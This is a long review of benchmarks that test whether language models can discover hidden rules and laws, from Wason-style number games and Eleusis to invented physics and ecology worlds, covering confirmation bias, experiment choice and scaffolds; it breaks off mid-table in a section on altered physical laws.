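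The models found 11% of the rules on average. Four found none, five found one, OpenAI's o1-preview found three, and Claude 3.6 Sonnet found four, though Sonnet found only three in each of two reruns. Eggsyntax and Case had spent about seven hours refining the prompt, mostly with Sonnet, which may have given Sonnet an advantage. With one attempt at each of ten rules, a lead of one rule is very weak evidence that Sonnet is better at the task than o1-preview.

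About a quarter of the attempts failed because the model, usually a small one, could not produce its answer in the required format. Most of the other failures looked like those of Wason's students. Models kept testing lists that fit their own hypotheses, despite the instructions. When a result contradicted a hypothesis, they sometimes added a special case instead of dropping the hypothesis. Often a model succeeded only if one of its first few hypotheses happened to be close to the rule.

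A small model from the Qwen family got full marks with a lucky first idea and a single informative test. The hidden rule was that no number may repeat, and this was the model's leading hypothesis from the first round. One of its first five lists contained a repeated number, and the grader rejected that list. The model then spent much of the next two rounds resubmitting lists for which it already had answers, before announcing the right rule.

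The post compares these results with the roughly 20% of Wason's student participants who solved his task on their first attempt. That is the fair figure to use because the models had only one final answer. But the students were given a deliberately misleading example, and their rule was the easiest of the ten. Eggsyntax and Case also played four informal rounds against each other with similar rules and solved all of them in two to eleven turns.

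They did not give the models any tools. One commenter suggested letting the model write each hypothesis as a short program and check it against every list so far, and suspected this would raise Sonnet's score to at least 70% on the full set of 60 rules. Eggsyntax thought there was perhaps a 30% chance of reaching that score in a day or two.

### How o1-preview missed a prime number

One rule that o1-preview failed to find was that the list must have a prime number of elements, regardless of what they are. The model's three examples had five, three and seven elements, and it then ran four rounds of tests.

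| Round | Leading hypothesis | Lists accepted | Lists rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The numbers share factors with one another | 7, 14, 21; 11, 22, 33; 4, 9, 25; 6, 10, 15; 23, 29, 31 | None |
| 2 | Any list of positive whole numbers | 0, 1, 2; −1, 2, 3; 5, 5, 5 | 1.5, 2.5, 3.5; the empty list |
| 3 | Any non-empty list of whole numbers | −5, −10, −15; 0, −1, 1 | 0; 100; 3.1415 |
| 4 | At least two whole numbers between −99 and 99 | −99, 99; −100, 50; 99, 100; 0, 0 | −50 |

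It concluded that a list must contain at least two whole numbers, and stopped with 15 rounds unused.

o1-preview did decent science in the early rounds. It dropped its idea about shared factors as soon as 4, 9, 25 contradicted it, and went on to try zero, negative numbers, decimals and an empty list. In the second round, though, the grader wrongly rejected 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, perhaps because the game was supposed to be about whole numbers. The list has three elements, so it fits the literal rule. The error gave o1-preview false evidence that the kind of number mattered, and its final answer still excluded decimals.

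That error probably slowed the model down, but it doesn't explain the failure. By the fourth round the model had evidence that length mattered, because every list with one element had failed. It had tested lists of zero, one, two and three elements, but never four. Any list of four whole numbers would have refuted its conclusion.

Under the model's hypothesis, a list of four whole numbers should fit, so trying one would have been a positive test. The final hypothesis was broader than the rule, as in the bottom row of the earlier table, so more negative tests would not have helped. The model went wrong by varying the numbers much more than the length of its lists. All four lists accepted in the last round had exactly two elements.

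### Teaching models to try the opposite

*Numberwang* was too small to show whether poor testing caused the failures or merely accompanied them. An earlier and somewhat larger study, WILT (Jhaveri and colleagues, 2024), hid a true-or-false rule about three numbers and let the model test up to 30 sets of three before it named the rule. The best model identified 26% of the 50 rules, but the study didn't look specifically at confirmation bias.

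In April 2026 Jhaveri and colleagues published a version to measure it. Each game starts from three numbers that fit four different rules, such as "all odd" and "the middle number is the largest", any of which may be the hidden one. The model states its current guess before every test, so a program can check whether the numbers the model tries next fit that guess. They ran 80 games for each of 11 set-ups, some of which used the same model with and without long reasoning before each answer. A game counted as solved if any guess in up to 45 turns was right.

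GPT-4o solved 11% of the games and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 73%. The measure of confirmation bias was Wason's ratio of negative to positive tests. His six successful students averaged 1.79 before they announced the rule, while those whose first answer was wrong averaged 0.24. No model scored above 0.72 with the ordinary prompt. Models with higher ratios tended to solve more games.

Qwen3-32B is one exception to that trend. When it reasoned at length, it solved 41% of the games instead of 33%, even though its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Long reasoning seems to have helped it in some other way, perhaps by producing better guesses from the same evidence.

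To find out whether better testing leads to more success, the researchers changed how the models tested. They borrowed two remedies from experiments on people:

- **Think-in-Opposites** tells the model to pick a property of the numbers it has just tried and construct a set that is opposite in that respect. After 8, 10, 12 it might try a decreasing set.
- **Dual-Goal** renames the answers. Sets that fit the hidden rule are called DAX and all others MED, and the model has to work out a rule for each.

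Klayman and Ha had already explained why the second remedy helps people. In an earlier study, participants who heard "DAX" and "MED" made even fewer negative tests than usual. They treated the two labels as separate hypotheses and ran positive tests of each. A positive test of the MED rule is also a negative test of the DAX rule, so they didn't have to overcome their habit of positive testing.

Among the six set-ups that reasoned at length, average success rose from 42% with the ordinary prompt to 56% with the remedies. For the others the effect was small or mixed, and Dual-Goal cut the success rate of Qwen3-32B without long reasoning from 33% to 10%. Because the remedies changed only the prompt, this is better evidence than a correlation that the models were missing solutions because they chose tests poorly. A score from an ordinary prompt can therefore understate what a model can do.

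Training can also instill the habit. Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on transcripts of the tests a model had chosen under Think-in-Opposites, and the trained models still found more rules when the instruction was removed. Some of the benefit carried over to mathematics, where the researchers told a model that its answer was wrong and let it try again up to five times. On problems from a 2025 American competition, the smaller model's final accuracy rose from 33% to 60%. The larger model's rose from 73% to 80%, a difference that could be due to chance.

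### Running out of good ideas

Both *Numberwang* and *Failing to Falsify* use number rules, and Wason's task is almost certainly in LLMs' training data. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, June 2026) uses words instead of numbers. The player sees three items, for example a pocketed bat, a skimmer and a tarsier, and has to find the examiner's hidden category. The items all come from a narrower category (here, vertebrates) inside the true one (animals), so the natural first guess is too specific, as in Wason's 1960 experiment. The player has 20 turns and can use each one to test three new items or to name the category. A player who names the wrong category loses only that turn.

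Twelve models played 100 games each. GPT-5.2-Chat won 75%, and the best model without long reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1, won 41%. Only 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were positive, compared with 66% to 82% for the models without long reasoning. Bertolazzi and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all 1,200 games. It predicts about an 88% chance of winning for a player that makes only negative tests and a 10% chance for one that makes only positive tests.

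The size of that effect depends heavily on the games' design. Bertolazzi and colleagues built the games so that the first hypothesis would be too narrow, and positive tests cannot reveal that error. They acknowledge this, and they had another LLM classify how each hypothesis related to the true category at every turn. For nearly every model, the hypothesis was too narrow in more than half of all tests. The 88% and 10% figures would be very different in a game whose rules were narrower than the obvious guess.

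One of GPT-5.2-Chat's wins shows the method working. Its starting items were a thermoreceptor, a lateral line (an organ fish use to sense movement in water) and a third eye. It wrongly guessed that the rule was sense organs. Two turns later it tried heart, kidney and lung, expecting a "no". The answer was "yes", and on the seventh turn it correctly guessed body parts.

In one of its losses, the model also made many negative tests. The items were a relay, a primary coil and a solenoid, and the hidden category was artifacts (things people make). By the tenth turn, feedback had shown that gears and springs fit the category and that rocks and trees did not. The model guessed "man-made components of engineered systems", which was close but incorrect. On turn 14, feedback showed that desks, sofas and lamps also fit. The model needed only to drop the part about engineered systems, but it instead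 tried non-living things, countable nouns and several rules about spelling and sound, such as words that end in a consonant, until it ran out of turns.

In 92% of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it likewise proposed at least one hypothesis about the words themselves rather than their meanings. These desperate guesses may be more a symptom of being stuck than a cause of it. Still, the lost game shows that a model can test its ideas properly and fail because it doesn't think of the right one, or comes within one word of it and moves on.

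As in *Numberwang*, a model did the judging, here a separate copy of the player. This time a person checked a sample of the verdicts from every game. Most models had judged 85% to 95% of the sample correctly, and their mistakes had no detectable effect on who won.

### Which objects switch on the machine

Games with a hidden rule test two skills at once, choosing informative experiments and drawing the right conclusion from the results. The Blicket test, which developmental psychologists designed for young children, can separate them. Some objects are "blickets", and depending on the rule, a machine lights up when any blicket is on it or only when all of them are. *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a text game in which a model moves one object at a time, for up to 32 steps, and then says which objects are blickets.

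With eight objects and two possible rules, there are 2⁹, or 512, possibilities. If every test could rule out half of the remaining possibilities, nine tests would be enough. The researchers wrote a simple program that always makes the move expected to rule out the most possibilities, and it solved every game. The models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek's reasoning model, did much worse with eight objects than with four, and worse again when the rule required all the blickets to be present. DeepSeek's reasoning model sometimes ruled out fewer possibilities than a program that moved objects at random.

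GX-Chen and colleagues then gave the models the observations that the ideal program had collected, so the models only had to interpret the data. In the harder condition every model improved, which shows that poor experiments had been part of the problem. DeepSeek's reasoning model became almost perfect, so its earlier mistakes had come mainly from collecting poor evidence. The other models still made mistakes, and GPT-4o did worse when all the blickets were needed than when one was enough, even with ideal data for both.

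Human adults also prefer the "any one will do" rule. When the evidence points to the other rule, four-year-olds usually accept it, but adults and most of the models tend not to. GX-Chen and colleagues suspect that LLMs learned this preference from text written by adults, though they didn't test this.

Their remedy is to have the model write many different hypotheses as short programs before it takes any action. The scaffold removes duplicates and treats the rest as equally likely. It then prompts the model to choose actions that eliminate as many hypotheses as possible, and discards each program that disagrees with a result. Given enough hypotheses at the start, the model did equally well under both rules. But the scaffold keeps track of which hypotheses remain, so the model doesn't have to, and the method depends on the true rule being on the initial list. That is easy to arrange with eight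 objects and much harder in a field where nobody knows what the candidates are.

Newer models also do better on this test. Jhaveri and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B with long reasoning on a version with an additional rule. It solved 57% of the games, and 86% when told to think in opposites.

### Knowing when to answer

A scientist also has to decide when the evidence is good enough to publish. Most of these games have little or no penalty for a wrong answer, but the card game Eleusis has one. Robert Abbott invented it in the 1950s as a simulation of scientific discovery. A secret rule, such as "the colours must alternate", determines which cards may join a line on the table, and the player learns the rule by trying cards. Louapre (2026), in *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?*, adapted the game for a single player and ran it in February with 26 rules, playing three rounds for each. A solved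 round scores 31 minus the number of turns taken, less two points for every wrong guess.

He also compared rules by running them as code rather than asking an LLM whether they mean the same thing. A model translates the player's answer into code, and a program runs the player's rule and the hidden rule through 100 random continuations and checks that they agree on every card. If the hidden rule is "same colour as the previous card" and the line began with a red card, "only red cards" counts as correct, because both rules accept the same cards from then on.

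Claude Opus 4.5 had the best average score, 17.0. GPT 5.2, at its high reasoning setting, found the rule in 95% of rounds, more than any other model, but scored only about 15. After identifying the right rule, it waited an average of 3.5 more turns before stating it. Most other models guessed too soon.

The models also reported a confidence level on every turn. When their reported confidence was 80%, they were often right only about 20% of the time. Under this scoring, waiting a turn loses one point and a wrong guess loses two. If p is the chance of being right, guessing now gains p points on average and loses 2(1 − p), so guessing is the better choice once p is above two thirds. Most models did not guess until they reported 80% or 90%, and this extra caution partly offset their overconfidence.

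The 20% figure probably makes the models look worse than they are. Louapre checked their beliefs on every turn, and a round usually ends soon after a model finds the right rule but can last 30 turns if it holds a wrong one. The hard rounds therefore contribute many more confident mistakes. GPT 5.2 was the best calibrated, which fits its low rate of wrong guesses, about one in every four rounds.

Some of the wrong rules were needlessly complicated. In one round the cards had to come in pairs of equal rank. Claude Haiku 4.5's rule included this requirement, but it also specified the suit for each position and limited each rank to two cards. The suit pattern fit every card accepted so far, but only by coincidence, and the three nines already in the line contradicted the limit. Louapre's data don't show whether the models also chose their cards badly, and he had no human players for comparison.

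### What improved, and why the scores don't line up

It is tempting to read the best results in order of date and see a steady climb.

| Game | Best result | Chances to name the rule |
|---|---|---|
| WILT, 2024 | 26% | One |
| *Numberwang*, January 2025 | Claude 3.6 Sonnet, 40% | One |
| Eleusis, February 2026 | GPT 5.2 High, 95% | Many, at two points for each mistake |
| *Failing to Falsify*, April 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 73% with the ordinary prompt | Up to 45 |
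| FalsifyBench, June 2026 | GPT-5.2-Chat, 75% | Up to 20 |

The last column alone could account for much of the difference. Wason's students scored 21% on the same games if you count only their first announcement and 72% if you count all of them. The rules also differ in difficulty. In Eleusis, every model found "only red cards" every time, but the models together found the hardest rule in 8% of rounds, so the overall percentage depends heavily on how many easy rules the designer included.

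Comparisons within one game are much safer, and they do show progress. In *Failing to Falsify*, GPT-4o, released in 2024, solved 11% of the games, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in 2025, solved 73%. On the most complex quarter of the Eleusis rules, DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, succeeded in 14% of rounds, and GPT 5.2 in 81%. The better models of 2026 also make far more negative tests when a game calls for them. Formatting errors spoiled a quarter of *Numberwang* but stopped no games in FalsifyBench, where players could retry a badly formed answer.

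It is less clear whether models have improved at judging how far to trust a hypothesis, or at finding a new one when the old ones have failed. All the models in these studies are older than GPT-6 Astra, which worked out the rules of nearly every ARC-AGI-3 game by September 2026, so current models may not have the same weaknesses.

Familiarity also affects the scores. In Eleusis, the models found "only face cards" more easily than its logical form would suggest, because people already have a name for that group of cards. One of *Numberwang*'s harder rules was easier than eggsyntax and Case expected, probably because it resembles the hailstone sequence, a well-known puzzle that halves even numbers and makes odd ones larger. They planned to follow the pilot with randomly generated worlds to rule out this kind of recognition.

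## Worlds with invented laws

The larger experiment that eggsyntax and Case planned replaces number rules with small universes randomly generated by a program. Each universe contains a few types of object, and each type has numeric or yes-or-no properties. The scientist can perform operations on an object or have one object perform them on another. Hidden causal rules, also random, determine what the operations do.

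The program also invents all the names, because real words would bring their usual connotations, according to *zorple-science* (eggsyntax, 2024), the notes published with the code. Each universe is used for only one experiment.

The model acts as the scientist, choosing experiments for an automated lab assistant to run. The assistant reports the results but never suggests an experiment. *Numberwang* mentions two ways to score the model at the end, either by having it predict the outcomes of new experiments or by having it write a report with all the equations.

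### A small world worked by hand

Suppose a world contains eight zorples. Each has a number called its zibblosity, and each either is or isn't quizzleplistic. You can splorficate or wuzzle a zorple. You start by splorficating a quizzleplistic zorple with a zibblosity of 4, and its zibblosity rises to 8.

At least four rules fit that result. The table shows what each predicts for the zorple you just tried and for two you might try next.

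| What splorficating does | Quizzleplistic, at 4 | Quizzleplistic, at 6 | Not quizzleplistic, at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles zibblosity | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Adds 4 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Sets it to 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Doubles it, but only in quizzleplistic zorples | 8 | 12 | 6 |

Trying another quizzleplistic zorple at 4 wouldn't help, because all four rules predict 8. A quizzleplistic zorple at 6 is better, but it can't distinguish the first rule from the last. The zorple in the final column gives a different number under every rule, so you splorficate that one, and it stays at 6.

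Only the last rule on your list survives. But you changed two things at once, so there are new candidates. Perhaps splorficating only works on zorples with a zibblosity below 5, or only works once per world. You wuzzle the same zorple and see that it has become quizzleplistic. Both new rules predict that its zibblosity will stay at 6 if you splorficate it again, but when you do, it goes to 12, as your surviving rule predicts.

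You have learned a lot about this world from four operations, but gaps remain. Wuzzling might have primed the zorple in some other way, which you could check by using a zorple that was quizzleplistic from the start. You also don't know whether wuzzling a quizzleplistic zorple would turn it back.

The designer can make such a world as hard as they like. Suppose an operation can have any of six effects on zibblosity and any of three on quizzleplisticity, under any of three conditions. That makes 54 possible rules for one operation, 2,916 combinations for two and about 8.5 million for four. A good experimenter needs far fewer tests than there are combinations, because most operations can be studied one at a time.

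### What invented names exclude

Nonsense names prevent a model from recalling facts about the world, but it can still use what it has read about how to investigate things. *Alien Biology*, a proposal for randomly generated organisms and ecosystems, assumes that a model has learned from text how to isolate a variable or diagnose an imbalance, and aims to measure how far the model can take those methods in a system it has never seen. The proposal compares this to multiplication, where someone can know the method and still make mistakes with ten-digit numbers. It predicts that current models will fail when they have to form a new concept during the task and build further concepts on it.

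This setup seems fair, since human scientists also learn their methods from other people. But success in a zorple world would show that a model can apply scientific method somewhere new, not that it could have invented the method.

Publicly, eggsyntax has said very little about the results. According to *General Reasoning in LLMs*, the experiment provides evidence that LLMs can do scientific research in toy novel domains, but unreliably. In February 2026 the page still listed the write-up as forthcoming, and none seems to have appeared since. Without it, others have no success rates, model names or transcripts to check, so other groups' invented worlds are much better evidence.

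### ARIA's five worlds

In June 2026, ARIA published results from five invented worlds, one each for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal inference. Each world has about five rules, and things in it behave in ways that would be completely atypical on Earth. Unlike zorples, these worlds belong to familiar subjects, so a model's scientific intuition can mislead it. ARIA keeps the rules secret to keep them out of training data, so outsiders can't judge how strange they are.

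ARIA's scaffold, called Albert, divides the work into roles. An Explorer makes the first observations with the world's three to six instruments. A Theorist then proposes several hypotheses, some riskier than others, with an experiment for each. A Director picks one to test, and a Technician runs the experiment without changing the plan. If the records grow too long for the model to read at once, a Chronicler condenses them. The cycle repeats until the Director submits a theory or 24 hours have passed. Because the roles are separate, ARIA can often trace a failure to poor hypotheses, a poor choice of experiment, sloppy execution or information lost in the summary.

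The strongest results came from GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | All 5 rules | 2 of 5 |
| Causal inference | All but one | All |
| Ecology, genetics and physics | No more than 3 of 5 in any | No more than 3 of 5 in any |

GPT-5.5 found at most about 18 of the 25 or so rules, and Gemini 3.5 Flash at most about 16. Each of the last three worlds had rules that no model found. Noise doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle, because Gemini found every rule in the causal world, the one with built-in randomness, but missed most of the rules in chemistry. ARIA tested models going back to Gemini 2.5 Pro and saw a large improvement over the most recent six months.

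ARIA's scoring is generous. Each model was scored on the best of its three runs in each world. Only exactly correct rules counted, but false ones were not penalised, so a theory with three correct rules and nine wrong ones would score the same as one with just the three correct rules. In a real laboratory, someone would have to spend months finding out which nine to discard. ARIA acknowledges this and describes plans to penalise false claims in future versions.

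### Whether extra tools help

ARIA also studied what to build around the model, using a different task in which the agent mixes 40 base compounds to make the best possible alloy. A recipe is a list of 40 numbers between 0 and 1, and each experiment returns noisy readings of conductivity, hardness, thermal stability and corrosion resistance. Each experiment after the first 15 lowers the score.

The noise makes it easy to choose the wrong alloy. Suppose 100 recipes all have a true quality of 70, and the readings have a standard deviation of 5. The best reading of the 100 will be about 82 or 83, just by luck. Since ARIA scores the submitted recipe on its true quality, an agent that submits the recipe with the best reading, without measuring it again, will often score lower than that reading.

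ARIA tested four models, two from OpenAI and two from Google, with 50 runs for each configuration. In the simplest configuration, the model could only use the instruments. In the others, it could also write and run programs, keep notes on strategy from earlier runs, or both. ARIA found "surprisingly little automatic benefit" from any of these additions.

With code, Gemini 3.1 made the best materials on average, but it ran about 159 experiments per attempt. GPT-5.4 ran about 35, and only about 22 when it also had notes. Google's models tended to write large optimisation programs that searched huge numbers of candidates and often ran out of time or memory, while OpenAI's models mostly wrote small scripts to test variations on the best recipe so far.

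The alloy task is a search for a good recipe and doesn't require the agent to work out any laws, so it isn't obvious that the result applies to discovery. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) is a closer test, made up of 70 text games written by hand, each with its own hidden rules and a hidden goal. The player sees a short string of symbols and presses keys to find out what happens. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. For every game, at least one person won on their first attempt, though many of the players were puzzle enthusiasts and some needed more than an hour. Claude Opus 5, the strongest model tested on all 70 games, won 50.

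Battleday and colleagues also gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a short description of each game's rules, with no advice on strategy. It won 69 games with the rules and 18 without them. The model could nearly always use the rules once it had them, but it had trouble finding them on its own.

General-purpose agent products, which let the model write code and keep files, did no better than a minimal scaffold on the hardest games wherever Battleday and colleagues could compare the two with the same model. This agrees with ARIA. A month later, however, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, got a clear improvement from a more specialized scaffold. It has the model write its theory of the game as a program, and it replays everything that has happened so far to find where the program's predictions are wrong. During play, it also checks each prediction and stops at the first wrong one.

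| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort | Games won with the basic scaffold | Games won with Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 11 of 21 | 19 of 21 |
| High | 16 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Maximum | 19 of 21 | 21 of 21 |

These results cover only the 21 public games, and results on the 49 private ones would be more convincing. But the form of the theory seems to matter. Zeng and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on ten difficult games from ARC-AGI-3, and its score fell from 72.9% to 58.8% when it wrote its theory in prose instead of as a program, and to 62.3% without the replay check. A program makes a definite prediction for every past move, so replaying those moves reveals any observations that the model's latest theory no longer explains. Giving a model a place to run code doesn't provide this check unless the model uses it for that purpose.

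The basic scaffold's results also suggest that a model can get much of the benefit by thinking for longer. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra won 19 games without Schema.

### Experiments on invisible forces

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) has 22 worlds that look more like physics. In each, particles move under a hidden law. For up to 16 rounds, the agent chooses where to put test particles, how fast they start and when to measure them, and gets back slightly noisy positions. At the end, it submits a short explanation and a program that predicts how particles will move.

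An attempt passes only if it meets two conditions:

- **Prediction:** on particles that the agent never saw, the program's mean squared error must be below 10% of the natural variation in their paths.
- **Explanation:** an LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.6, compares the explanation with a rubric written by physicists and must give it at least 9 out of 10.

The worlds are unusual but not wholly unfamiliar. In one, the force weakens with distance much faster than gravity does, as in the Yukawa potential, which a physics graduate would recognise. Others have a steady drift in one direction or an outward push like the expansion of the universe. The prompt doesn't indicate which law applies, so the agent has to experiment, but a model that has learned a lot of exotic physics has a useful list of candidates.

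In results published in May 2026, eleven models each attempted every world five times. Claude Opus 4.7 passed an average of 26.4% of the worlds per attempt, and it passed half of them at least once in five attempts. GPT-5.5 averaged 21.7% per attempt and passed 36.4% at least once. No other model averaged more than 4.5% per attempt, and four never passed a world. GPT-5.4, the previous GPT model, averaged 0.9%.

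Wiemann and colleagues tested whether the agents chose good experiments by running a version in which the test particles started from random positions. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better when they chose the positions themselves. The choice made little difference for the open models, which suggests their experiments were about as informative as random ones. Opus 4.7 kept improving with extra rounds, up to 16. GPT-5.5 was ahead with two, four or eight rounds, but its explanations stopped improving after four, and further rounds mainly made its numbers more accurate.

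Two runs by Claude Opus 4.7 that differed only in the random seed show how much one choice can matter. In this world, the force alternates between pulling and pushing, with a strength proportional to cos(πt/2), so a full cycle takes four units of time. In the first run, the model noticed that the particles' speeds rose and fell, measured them over much longer times, found the oscillation and submitted the right law after four rounds.

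In the second run, the model decided early on that the force was a pull that weakened with distance but did not change over time. It then measured over shorter and shorter periods. The true force is still 95% of its initial strength at t = 0.2, but it falls to zero at t = 1 and becomes an equally strong push by t = 2. A constant pull therefore fits better when the measurement is shorter. The model submitted its wrong law with 11 of its 16 rounds unused.

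### Things the agent cannot see

The strongest models failed most consistently in worlds with something hidden. One world has 20 visible particles and 10 invisible ones that also exert a force, like dark matter. Neither Claude Opus 4.7 nor GPT-5.5 suggested invisible sources in any run. Opus 4.7 made the visible particles' force stronger to compensate, and GPT-5.5 added a nonexistent trap around the centre. In one run, Opus 4.7 measured an acceleration near the particles that was 6.7 times what the visible ones could produce, and attributed this to noise and chaotic motion.

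Another world has 30 fixed particles that look identical but are of three kinds. Two kinds attract, with strengths of 1 and 3, and the third repels with a strength of 2. The two best models failed in all ten of their attempts, each time giving every particle the same strength.

If the three kinds are equally common, their average strength is (1 + 3 − 2)/3, or about 0.67, so from far away the whole group pulls roughly like 30 identical particles of that strength. Up close, the forces look very different because a third of the particles push. Placing a test particle close to a single source would have measured that source's strength directly, but neither model did this. In one run, GPT-5.5 also had four fits in a row get stuck at about the same large error, a strong sign that the form of the law was wrong, but it kept the same kind of law.

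Wiemann and colleagues blame most failures on insufficient experimentation, but their more detailed analysis is less one-sided. For the 11 public worlds, they had Claude Opus 4.7 sort every run that failed on prediction by the main cause of failure.

| Main cause of failure | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Never considered the right kind of law | 6 | 9 |
| Experiments didn't separate the rival hypotheses | 8 | 1 |
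| Program broke down when particles came very close | 2 | 8 |
| Code didn't match the model's own reasoning | 5 | 0 |
| Dismissed a real effect as noise | 4 | 0 |
| Stopped experimenting at the wrong time | 3 | 0 |
| Ignored warnings from the fitting tool | 2 | 2 |

The exact counts are not reliable, because a model classified its own failures and had to choose one cause for each. The most common cause overall was not considering the right kind of law. More data would help with that only if it prompted the model to think of something new.

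### Predicting without explaining

Runs often meet one of the two pass conditions but not the other. On prediction alone, GPT-5.5 passed 64% of its runs in the public worlds and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 45%. Across all 22 worlds, GPT-5.5 also had the smaller average error, but Opus 4.7 passed more often when explanations were counted too.

One run by Qwen3.5 shows that a wrong law can predict well. The one thing the model had to discover was that the force in its world weakens more slowly with distance than under the usual laws, but it submitted an ordinary inverse-square law. Its predictions were still almost perfect, presumably because the two laws are hard to tell apart at the distances in the test. The judge gave the explanation 5 out of 10.

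Conversely, in a world with a simple inverse-square attraction, GPT-5.5 identified the force correctly but still failed on prediction in four of its five runs. One of the test particles heads straight for the source, where the calculated force becomes enormous, and a small flaw in the program can send the particle far away. In one run it ended up 252 units from the centre. This is a programming mistake, and it is little evidence of whether the model understood the law.

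### What newer models do

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are no longer among the strongest models, and the only later study to reuse these worlds, *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, used smaller models such as Gemini 3.7 Flash. It tested a scaffold that records each hypothesis, the evidence for and against it, and the questions that remain open. The scaffold reduced prediction error by up to 94.1% compared with the best of three other scaffolds.

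The best evidence on current models comes from *Unsatz*, in which Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) generated 80 worlds in 20 domains, including ecology, chemical reactions, waves and networks. A program draws each world from a private random seed. In most domains it also discards any world whose equations match one of 300 named laws, although only about one in 20,000 does in the two domains where the researchers counted matches.

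The agent runs experiments within a limited budget and writes its theory as a short program. A separate tool fits the program's numbers to the data, so the agent only has to get the form right. The final program must predict the results of hidden experiments that go beyond the ones the agent could run, with more extreme conditions, new kinds of intervention and much longer runs. In most worlds, the program passes if its error on even the hardest group of tests is below a tenth of the system's own variation.

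GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 worlds and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38. The other seven models solved between 17 and 24. Of the 64 worlds without randomness in their laws, Astra solved 39, while conventional programs for finding equations solved 14 with their results combined. In worlds where nothing changed over time, these programs did about as well as the best agents.

These results are impressive because nobody could have looked up the answers. When Ji and colleagues repeated a selection of worlds with the top two models, only 78% of the new outcomes matched the original ones, which supports what eggsyntax said about reliability.

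Ji and colleagues could also measure how often an agent failed despite having good enough data, which Wiemann and colleagues had to estimate. They fitted the true form of the law to the data from each of the 490 failed attempts. In 55% of cases the fitted law passed the hidden tests, so the agent had collected good enough data but had the wrong theory. In another 37% it passed only if the fitting tool started from the true parameter values, and in 9% the data were inadequate.

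The researchers then swapped data between agents. In the worlds that GPT-6 Astra had solved, its theories passed 193 times out of 210 when fitted to data from agents that had failed. Those agents' theories passed 11 times out of 197 when fitted to Astra's data. In these worlds, good agents differ from poor ones mostly in how well they interpret the data.

This partly reflects the design. Each budget allows at least two and a half times as much data as a good investigator needs, and even random experiments were often enough to fit the true law. Choosing experiments well would matter more if they were scarcer. The result still weakens the idea that models fail mainly because they don't experiment enough.

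Leaving out the networks, agents succeeded in 71% of attempts in worlds where they could measure every changing quantity and 23% where at least one was hidden. Most of the difficulty remained when Ji and colleagues repeated 18 of the worlds with four agents and showed them the hidden quantities. Successes rose from 8 to 17 in 72 attempts. The agents no longer had to imagine the unseen quantities, but they still had to work out what equations those quantities followed.

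### When a better fit makes a worse theory

Agents in these worlds see how well a theory fits the data they have collected, and many treat that fit as the goal. In one ecology world, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash revised its theory and reduced the error on the data it had collected by 76%, but the error on the hidden tests rose from 0.29 to 126.

In the revised theory, a population b at the lowest feed rate changes at the rate −0.427b + 0.441b². When b is 0.5, the rate is about −0.10, so the population shrinks, as it did in the experiments. When b is 2, the rate is about +0.91, and growth speeds up as the population gets larger. The switch from shrinking to growth comes at 0.97, a level the population never reached in the experiments at that feed rate. One of the hidden tests uses a different feed rate, where the switch comes at 1.8. The population in that test starts at about 7.3, so the predicted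 population grows without limit.

An experiment with as large a starting population as the budget and equipment allowed might have exposed the problem. Many agents made the same kind of mistake. In 235 of the 510 attempts in which an agent submitted more than one theory, the last one predicted worse than an earlier one. Only seven of those attempts went from solving the world to not solving it.

Of the 230 theories that passed, 224 still contained different terms from the real law, and 25 had the wrong number of hidden quantities. GPT-6 Astra solved one ecology world with a theory that mixed up which population eats which resource. Ji and colleagues count such theories as successes because their predictions hold up under conditions the agent never saw, which is a much harder test than fitting old data. A judge like the one in DiscoverPhysics might well have failed some of them. Accurate predictions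 may be enough for someone who wants to control a system, but a scientist who applies the theory to a new problem needs its parts to be right.

A follow-up provides some evidence for that last point. Agents investigated a second world that shared one mechanism with the first. Those that started with a correct theory of the first world solved the second in 15 of 42 attempts, compared with 5 of 64 for those without one.

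All of these agents at least knew they were supposed to find out how their world worked. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 12 models in simulated rooms with altered physics and gave them no task. GPT-6 Astra discovered the change and supported its finding with experiments in 16.7% of runs, and the other 11 models never did. Telling Astra to look for altered laws, with a clue for each room, raised its rate to only 28.6%.

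## Known laws that have been altered

Part of a scientist's job is noticing when something well known is wrong. Invented worlds leave this out, but altered laws test it, because an agent succeeds only if it trusts its measurements over its memory.

In the tests below, the agent is always told to find a law, unlike in the simulated rooms of Yang and colleagues. In SciGame, it is also told that the world may not follow familiar laws. These tests therefore measure whether a model can replace a law it knows, but not whether it would question that law unprompted.

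### Changing gravity without upsetting the units

In Newton's law, F = G·m₁·m₂/r², the constant G has units of N·m²/kg², so the metres and kilograms cancel and leave newtons. If a designer changes r² to r^1.5, the units no longer balance. The designer therefore replaces G with a new constant, G′, in units of N·m^1.5/kg², so that checking the units doesn't reveal the change.

Tianshi Zheng and colleagues used this method to build *NewtonBench*. They took 12 well-known laws from different areas of physics and changed their exponents, operators (such as plus or times) or functions (such as sine). Each law has nine altered versions across three levels of difficulty. The table shows one series for gravity, starting from two equal masses.

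| Law | Force when m₁ doubles | Force when r doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Newton: G·m₁·m₂/r² | × 2 | × 0.25 |
| Easy: G′·m₁·m₂/r^1.5 | × 2 | × 0.35 |
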